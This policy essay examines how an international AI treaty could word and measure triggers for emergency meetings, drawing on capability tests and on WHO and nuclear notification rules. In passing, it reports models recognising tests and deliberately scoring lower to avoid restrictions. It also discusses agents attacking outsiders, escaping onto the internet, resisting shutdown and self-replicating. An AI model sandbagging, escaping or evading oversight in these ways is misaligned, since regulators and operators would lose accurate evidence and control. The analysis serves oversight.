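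The result also depends heavily on how hard the testers try. A model with a 10% chance of breaking into a network on each attempt will break into about 2 networks out of 20 if it gets one attempt at each. If it gets ten independent attempts at each, its chance on any one network rises to 65%, and it will break into about 13. The model is the same, but only the second test would oblige the parties to meet. Better instructions, more time and better tools can also raise the success rate. Attackers may spend months finding what works, so a quick test by an evaluator with limited access gives only a lower bound on what a model can do.

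Some models can also recognise that they are being tested. They may then behave better than they otherwise would, or do less than their best, and either way the result is too reassuring. Pachocki expects this awareness to increase in more capable models. The problem is worst for tests of how a model chooses to behave. It also means that the parties should be slower to accept a low score than a high one, because a model can fail for many reasons but cannot complete an attack by accident.

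### Making the tests good enough

The parties could reduce these errors by using several tests together. Suppose they have three tests, each as reliable as the 20-network one, and must meet if a model passes at least two. If the errors are independent, the chance of a needless meeting over the 10% model falls from 13% to about 5%, and the chance of catching the 30% model rises from 89% to 97%. The errors will not be fully independent, since the same tester or the same weak instructions could spoil all three tests. Using several tests helps most when they differ in kind, for example a simulated attack, an expert review of the model's work and a study with human users.

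The parties could also allow for error with a safety margin. If danger begins when models can do 80-hour tasks, and the estimate may be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, they could agree to meet when a model is measured at 40 hours. Its true figure would then lie between 20 and 80, so they would meet up to eight months before the danger begins, and at the latest just as it begins. The less precise the measurement, the earlier they would have to meet. For Opus 4.6, the top of the interval was 5.5 times the estimate. To allow for an error that large, the parties would have to meet at about 15 hours, which would be ten months too early if the estimate was right.

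Joint testing by government institutes would deal with differences in method. Two institutes, perhaps one American and one Chinese, could agree on the tasks, the number of attempts, the tools and the time, and then each test the model separately. Any gap between their results would directly measure how much the result depends on the tester. Joint testing would also answer the suspicion that a company or its government had arranged a low score. But a government might not want a rival to see its hardest cyber tests, or a company's strongest unreleased model. The institutes could keep some tasks secret and exchange only results, though each would then have to trust parts of the other's work that it couldn't check.

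The most direct evidence comes from studies of people. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes a test in which novices simulate the main steps of a biological attack, some with access to a model and some without. The difference in success rates between the two groups measures how much the model helps, so evaluators don't have to guess from a benchmark what an amateur could do with a chatbot.

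Studies that compare novices working with and without a model need many participants. If 5% of novices succeed without the model and 15% succeed with it, researchers need about 140 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With 20 in each group, they would expect one success without the model and three with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Recruiting and supervising 280 people takes time, and a new leading model may be released before the study ends. These studies also cover only misuse and cannot show whether a model would escape its operators' control.

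### Enough for a meeting

How accurate a measure must be depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Let *F* be the harm from acting when there was no danger, and *M* the harm from failing to act when there was. Acting makes sense when the probability of danger is higher than *F* / (*F* + *M*). If a needless meeting does a twentieth as much harm as a missed one, the parties should meet whenever that probability is above about 5%. If needlessly halting an industry does as much harm as failing to order a necessary halt, they should order one only when the probability is above 50%. These ratios are invented, but the difference between them is realistic.

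Opus 4.6 falls between the two. If the treaty threshold had been 20 hours, the estimate of 12 hours would have been below it, but the interval extended to 66 hours. If the error follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, there was a little over a one-in-four chance that the true figure exceeded 20 hours. That is more than enough reason to require the parties to meet, but the chance is far too low to justify a halt.

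| Measure | Could it oblige the parties to meet? | Why it could not oblige anyone to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous-capability tests | Yes, if independent institutes repeat them under fixed conditions | Results depend on effort, and simulations leave out real obstacles |
| Composite index | Yes, at a fixed level, if one body calculates it | It does not identify any particular danger |
| Task length | Yes, with a wide margin | The error can amount to a year or more of progress |
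| Perplexity | Only together with tests of the trained model | It misses reinforcement learning and is easy to game |
| Departure from trend | Only if two different measures agree | The result depends on the choice of curve |
| Studies of novices | Too slow to call a first meeting | They could support a decision to stop one kind of misuse, but not an automatic rule |

Dangerous-capability tests are the best of these, because delegates would arrive knowing what they had to discuss. A composite index would be useful for catching dangers that nobody has written a test for. Perplexity and trend rules are better suited to a lighter duty, under which a developer would have to notify its government and have the model tested. Delegates could commission a study of novices at their first meeting and reconvene when they had the results.

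## How to word a trigger when the science is contested

Negotiators must put even a good measure into words, and a government that would rather not meet will look for a way around those words. If the treaty requires a meeting after "a significant advance in dangerous AI capabilities", any government could answer that the latest advance was not significant, or not dangerous, and nobody could prove it wrong. If it requires a meeting when a model scores 50% on a named test, the score is much harder to deny. But models may reach near-perfect scores on that test within about a year, and a model that is dangerous in a way the test doesn't measure won't trigger the rule.

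Existing laws can be too vague or too narrow. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) points out that the EU's phrase "serious harm to a person's health" assumes a measurable level of seriousness, but developers have no such measure. California's threshold for catastrophic risk is exact, but a cyber breach that affected 10,000 people and caused documented psychological harm would fall below it.

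### Where the experts disagree

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account of where scientists agree and disagree. More than 100 experts contributed, and over 30 countries and international organisations, including China but not the United States, nominated advisers.

Experts disagree most about loss of control. Some think outcomes as bad as human extinction are plausible. Others think AI will never gain the necessary abilities, or that monitoring would catch dangerous behaviour first. Much of this disagreement is about the future, including how capable AI will become, how it will tend to behave and where people will use it, so better tests of today's models can settle only part of it.

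Bengio and colleagues list seven abilities that could matter, including deception, evading oversight and copying oneself, but experts do not agree on which combination would be enough, or at what level. The abilities may also interact in ways nobody yet understands. A treaty that set a separate level for each could miss a model just below all seven.

Experts do not even agree on what "loss of control" means. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) found no common, clear and usable definition, either in AI research or in other safety-critical industries. Bengio and colleagues say control is lost when regaining it is extremely costly or impossible, and they concentrate on systems that actively undermine control. Singapore AISI also includes cases where people passively hand over control. Neither definition clearly covers the agents in the British test of July 2026, whose attacks on outsiders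 went unnoticed for three days.

Scientific summaries also go out of date. Bengio and colleagues used evidence from before December 2025 and wrote that AI agents could not yet work alone for long periods. By November 2026 the best models were finishing software tasks that take a person a working week.

There is more agreement about what to watch for than about how probable the harm is. The Singapore agenda lists autonomous replication and resistance to shutdown among the "precursor capabilities" that make the risk easier to assess. A trigger should depend on whether capabilities like these have been observed, and the parties can argue about probability when they meet.

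### Four diseases and four questions

The International Health Regulations, which the World Health Organization (WHO) administers, have to work for diseases nobody has seen before. WHO's *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024) contains the current text, which took effect for most countries in September 2025. Each government must assess events on its territory using a flowchart in Annex 2 and, if the result requires it, notify WHO within 24 hours of the assessment.

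Four diseases bypass the questions in the flowchart. Even one case of smallpox, polio from a wild virus, SARS or human influenza of a new subtype obliges a government to notify. For other diseases, such as cholera and Ebola, and for any other event of potential international concern, officials ask:

- Is the public health impact serious?
- Is the event unusual or unexpected?
- Is there a significant risk of international spread?
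- Is there a significant risk of international travel or trade restrictions?

A government must notify if it answers yes to any two of the four questions. To stay silent, it must answer no to at least three, which is harder to defend than a single no. Of the 16 possible sets of answers, 11 require notification. Non-binding guidance divides the four questions into 11 smaller ones, and a yes to any of these counts as a yes to the question it falls under. Some are easy to check, such as whether foreign officials or the international media have asked for more information.

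Covid-19 shows why the regulations need the questions as well as the list. An older version of the flowchart, *Decision Instrument for the Assessment and Notification of Events*, does not mention clusters of severe respiratory disease with an unknown cause. Governments added these clusters in 2024, more than four years after one appeared in Wuhan. But the older version covered events "of unknown causes or sources", so officials could have applied the questions to Covid-19 before the disease had a name.

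WHO can take up reports from other sources without waiting for the affected government. If it asks the government to verify them, the government must reply within 24 hours. WHO's Director-General then decides whether the event is an international emergency, with advice from an Emergency Committee of experts. The affected government may put its case to the committee but cannot ask for a postponement to do so. The committee can meet by video or electronic messages.

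### A general standard for nuclear accidents

Governments adopted the International Atomic Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* on 26 September 1986, five months after the Chernobyl disaster. The convention has no list of accidents and no numerical threshold for radioactivity. It applies if an accident releases radioactive material, or is likely to, and the material has crossed or may cross a border in a way that "could be of radiological safety significance for another State".

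The convention lists the facilities and activities it covers, from reactors to radioactive power sources in space, so a government cannot easily argue that a particular plant is outside its scope. It describes the consequences in general terms, using "likely", "may" and "could", which keeps the standard of proof low. A government does not have to know that radiation has reached its neighbour, or that it will do any harm there, for the trigger to apply.

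The weak point is the word "significance", because the government that had the accident is the first to judge what is significant. A neighbour that disagrees can ask for consultations. If the dispute isn't settled within a year, by which time the radiation will have arrived, the neighbour can take it to arbitration or the International Court of Justice, unless either state has opted out.

| | Health regulations | Nuclear convention |
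|---|---|---|
| Event | One of four diseases, or two yeses to four questions | An accident that could be significant for another state's radiological safety |
| Deadline for notification | 24 hours after assessment | "Forthwith" |
| If the government stays silent | WHO can use other reports and demand a reply | Other states can start a dispute |
| After notification | Experts advise WHO | Affected states can ask for consultations |
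| Must the parties meet? | No | No |

Both agreements begin with notification, and neither obliges the parties to meet after an outbreak or accident. The nuclear convention provides for a conference only to consider amendments, and only if a majority of the parties request it. An AI treaty could copy how these agreements describe events, but it would have to add a duty to meet.

### A list and a general clause

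Gomez and colleagues based their immediate triggers, such as the theft of a model's weights, on WHO's list of four diseases. An AI treaty could likewise start with a short list of events that always require a meeting, and use questions to decide whether other events do too.

It would be hard to tell whether an event involving AI is unexpected. Doctors know roughly how many cases of cholera to expect in a given place and season, but nobody knows what is normal for a model that came out last week. Developers could write down what they expect a model to do before they test it. An event would then count as unexpected if it fell outside that forecast, and an inspector could check whether it did.

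### Things that anyone can check

Negotiators can also replace a contested idea with an observable proxy, meaning something that people can see and that tends to accompany the danger. Bengio and colleagues define all seven abilities by what a system does and what effect it has, without assuming anything about what it wants or experiences. A treaty could go further:

| Contested phrase | Possible proxy |
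|---|---|
| Loss of control | The system acted against outsiders and nobody stopped it for 24 hours |
| Resisting shutdown | The system was still running ten minutes after its operator ordered it to stop |
| Self-replication | The system copied its weights to a server outside the developer's network |
| Deception | The system's account of its actions contradicts the logs |

A proxy has to be rare as well as visible. The last proxy would be a bad trigger because chatbots often misdescribe what they have done, so the parties would have to meet constantly.

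The danger also depends on where a system operates. An agent that can create cloud servers has ways to copy itself that a customer-service chatbot lacks. The treaty could therefore require parties to report smaller lapses by systems that run energy grids, payment networks or cloud platforms.

Proxies based on test scores can fail if models underperform on the tests. In some experiments that Bengio and colleagues describe, models scored lower than usual on capability tests after learning that a high score would lead to restrictions on their use. A published treaty would contain that kind of information, and future models could be trained on it. Drafters can reduce the problem by keeping the exact tasks secret and by giving more weight to what systems do outside tests.

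### Who has to prove what

The EU presumes that a model above its compute threshold has high-impact capabilities and lets the provider argue otherwise. A treaty could similarly require a meeting after a listed event unless the party concerned showed that there was no danger, which would put the burden of proof on the party that has the evidence.

A government must not be able to use the rebuttal to delay the meeting by repeatedly asking for another month to gather evidence. Adopting the health regulations' ban on postponement would prevent this, since the party could make its case at any time before the meeting but could not move the date. If the party's best evidence was secret and it refused to share it, the presumption would stand.

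For events that are not on the list, the treaty should require a party to give notice when it has "reason to believe" that one has happened. A party can have reason to believe something at far lower odds than "more likely than not", which is what a claimant usually has to show in an ordinary civil lawsuit. The treaty should define "reason to believe" as facts that would make a reasonable official suspect the event. If the test were what officials themselves believed, they could avoid the duty by not asking questions.

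AI companies already act when they only suspect a risk, as Anthropic and several others did when they added safeguards to new models in 2025. If a treaty required more certainty than this, governments would not have to act until after the companies had.

An AI treaty should not copy the health regulations' definition of scientific evidence, which is information that provides a level of proof "based on the established and accepted methods of science". Epidemiology has such methods, but Bengio and colleagues call research into measuring AI's capabilities and effects immature and fragmented, so a government could use this definition to dismiss almost any AI test as unscientific.

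### Numbers that can change

Numbers in an annex are easier to update only if the annex has a faster amendment procedure than the treaty. Annex 2 of the health regulations has no such procedure. Governments adopted the latest changes on 1 June 2024, and these took effect more than 15 months later, on 19 September 2025. At the recent pace, about ten new AI models would take the lead in that time.

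The health regulations do have one feature worth copying, which is that an amendment binds every country that does not reject it within ten months. Under the nuclear convention, two-thirds of all the parties must adopt an amendment, and it then binds only those that expressly accept it. If an AI treaty followed the nuclear convention's rule, its members could soon be using different thresholds, and some would have to attend meetings that others could ignore. It would be better to let a new threshold take effect for everyone after, say, 60 days unless a third of the parties objected.

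### Could the UN's scientific panel settle the facts?

Somebody has to decide whether a disputed event has happened. The parties are poorly suited to decide because many of them have companies to protect. A panel of scientists could do it instead, as long as it could still reach a decision when its members disagreed.

WHO's Review Committee, which is separate from the Emergency Committee and advises on how the regulations work, decides by majority. Any member who disagrees can add a dissenting opinion, with reasons, to the report. But a majority may be too much to require before the parties to an AI treaty have to meet. If 5 of 15 specialists thought that a model might be copying itself across the internet, few governments would want to wait until another three agreed. Dissenting opinions would still be useful, because delegates would know before they arrived which facts the experts disputed.

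The obvious candidate is the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Its members come from every region and serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. The UN Innovation Network's *The Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* describes the panel's mandate as documenting both scientific consensus and disagreements, which is close to what a treaty would need.

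But the panel's job is to review research. In *A/RES/79/325* (2025), the UN General Assembly asks it to synthesise and analyse existing work in an annual summary report that is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". There would be no research yet on an event that has only just happened. To make a finding on it, the panel would need the developer's logs and would have to reach an answer within days.

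The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI also has a weak record on dissent so far. Its *Preliminary Report* (2026) represents "a broad consensus", and no member has to endorse every point. Tech Policy Press' *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* objects that this smooths over the disagreements the panel is supposed to document. It also criticises the lack of declarations of individual members' interests, though it says this is not evidence of undue influence. A government that disliked a finding would question the financial interests of the members behind it.

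The panel may not want its findings to trigger meetings either. Tanner and colleagues report that its co-chairs, Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, declined to make policy recommendations because they thought this would politicise the panel's evidence. A finding that automatically obliged governments to meet would have political consequences even if it were purely factual. Bengio has also signed several calls for international controls on AI, so a government that opposed a meeting could question his neutrality.

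The United States would probably object in any case. According to the Inquirer, a Philippine newspaper, an American official complained that the selection of members was not transparent and said the country would not "cede authority over AI to international bodies" that authoritarian governments might influence.

Under its present mandate, the UN panel could not decide whether an event had occurred, but it could review once a year which proxies still make sense. For urgent findings, the treaty would need its own smaller panel, perhaps 15 specialists whom the parties had nominated in advance. These specialists would have access to developers' records and would publicly declare their interests. The United States and China would each be more likely to accept a panel they had helped to choose.

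### How much proof to require

The reasoning that justifies a meeting over an uncertain test score can also be put in money. Let *p* be the probability that an alarm is real, *L* the loss that an early meeting would avert if it is, and *C* the cost of the meeting. The parties should meet when

*p* × *L* > *C*

Suppose a meeting costs $10 million, including the disruption it causes. The danger, if real, would do $100 billion of damage, and an early meeting has a 1% chance of preventing it. *L*, the expected damage the meeting would prevent if the danger is real, is then $1 billion, so the parties should meet whenever *p*, the probability that the danger is real, is above 1%. A scientist who puts *p* at 2% and one who puts it at 40% should both want the meeting, even though they would disagree about much else.

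The result depends heavily on how likely a meeting is to prevent the damage. If an early meeting has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of doing so, *L* falls to $10 million, and the meeting isn't worth its cost even when the alarm is certainly real. So a government that demands strong proof may doubt diplomacy more than it doubts the danger, and in that case more evidence about AI will not change its mind.

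A low standard also produces many false alarms when real dangers are rare. Suppose developers release 40 advanced models a year, one of which is dangerous, and a test flags 90% of dangerous models and 5% of harmless ones. The parties can then expect 0.9 warranted meetings a year and 39 × 0.05 = 1.95 unwarranted ones, so about a third of their roughly three meetings a year would be warranted.

| Assumptions | Meetings a year | Share warranted |
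|---|---|---|
| As above | 2.9 | 32% |
| False alarms for 20% of harmless models | 8.7 | 10% |
| One dangerous model every five years | 2.2 | 8% |
| A second, independent test must confirm the first | 0.9 | 89% |

All these shares are well above 1%, so the formula would justify all the meetings. But it treats each alarm separately. If repeated false alarms lead governments to send junior staff, an early meeting averts less, so *L* falls and the standard of proof should rise.

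Requiring a second test to confirm the first removes most false alarms if the two tests' errors are independent, but it raises the share of dangerous models that escape detection from 10% to 19%. The parties could avoid part of this trade-off by holding a short video meeting after the first alarm and travelling only if a second test confirmed it. A video call costs little, so it makes sense even when the alarm is probably false.

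### An illustrative clause

The following clause combines these devices. It is an illustration, not a proposal from any government, and its numbers are placeholders.

> A Party shall notify all other Parties within 48 hours if it has reason to believe that an event listed in the Annex has occurred, or is about to occur, under its jurisdiction. It shall do the same for any other AI event if it has reason to believe that at least two of these statements are true: (a) the event caused, or could have caused, severe harm, meaning at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage; (b) the system did something outside its developer's written forecast; (c) the system affected people or computers without authorisation. The Parties shall meet within 14 days of notification of an event in Part A of the Annex, unless two-thirds of the Panel find that it poses no significant danger to another Party. For any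 other notified event, the Panel shall report within 5 days, with reasons and dissents, and the Parties shall meet within 14 days of the report if one third of the Panel find that the event may pose such a danger. A change to the Annex that the Panel proposes shall take effect after 60 days unless one third of the Parties object. Part A of the Annex lists three events: a model succeeds on 4 of 20 simulated networks, and a second institute confirms the result; a system acts against outsiders and nobody stops it for 24 hours; a developer plans a training run above 5 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP. Part B lists one event: a developer plans to train a general-purpose model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP.

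Suppose first that a new model gets a record score on a general benchmark. The Annex does not list record scores. The score might be outside the developer's forecast, but the model harmed nobody and affected no outsiders, so at most one of the three statements is true and the party does not have to notify. That seems right, since a new model takes the lead about every seven weeks. If the same model could also break into power stations, the clause would work only if somebody ran the cyber test.

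If a company plans to train a general-purpose model with 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, its government must notify the others within 48 hours, because the planned run is above the line in Part B. The run is well below the line in Part A, which is ten times the estimated size of Grok 4's training run, so it does not automatically trigger a meeting. The Panel probably would not call a meeting over size alone, but five of its 15 members could call one if the company's training method worried them.

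The hardest case is a harmless escape. During a company's internal test, an agent finds a way onto the internet and copies some files to a stranger's server. An engineer shuts it down three hours later, and nobody suffers a loss. The 24-hour rule does not apply, but the agent affected a computer without authorisation and did something its developer had not forecast. The government must therefore notify the other parties by day 2, and the Panel must report by day 7. Some members would call it an engineering failure and others a warning. If five of them saw a possible danger to other countries, the parties would meet by day 21.

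This case also shows that a developer could keep statement (b) from ever being true by forecasting every kind of misbehaviour it could think of. The drafters could close this loophole by requiring a probability for each forecast and treating anything the developer had thought less than 5% likely as unexpected.
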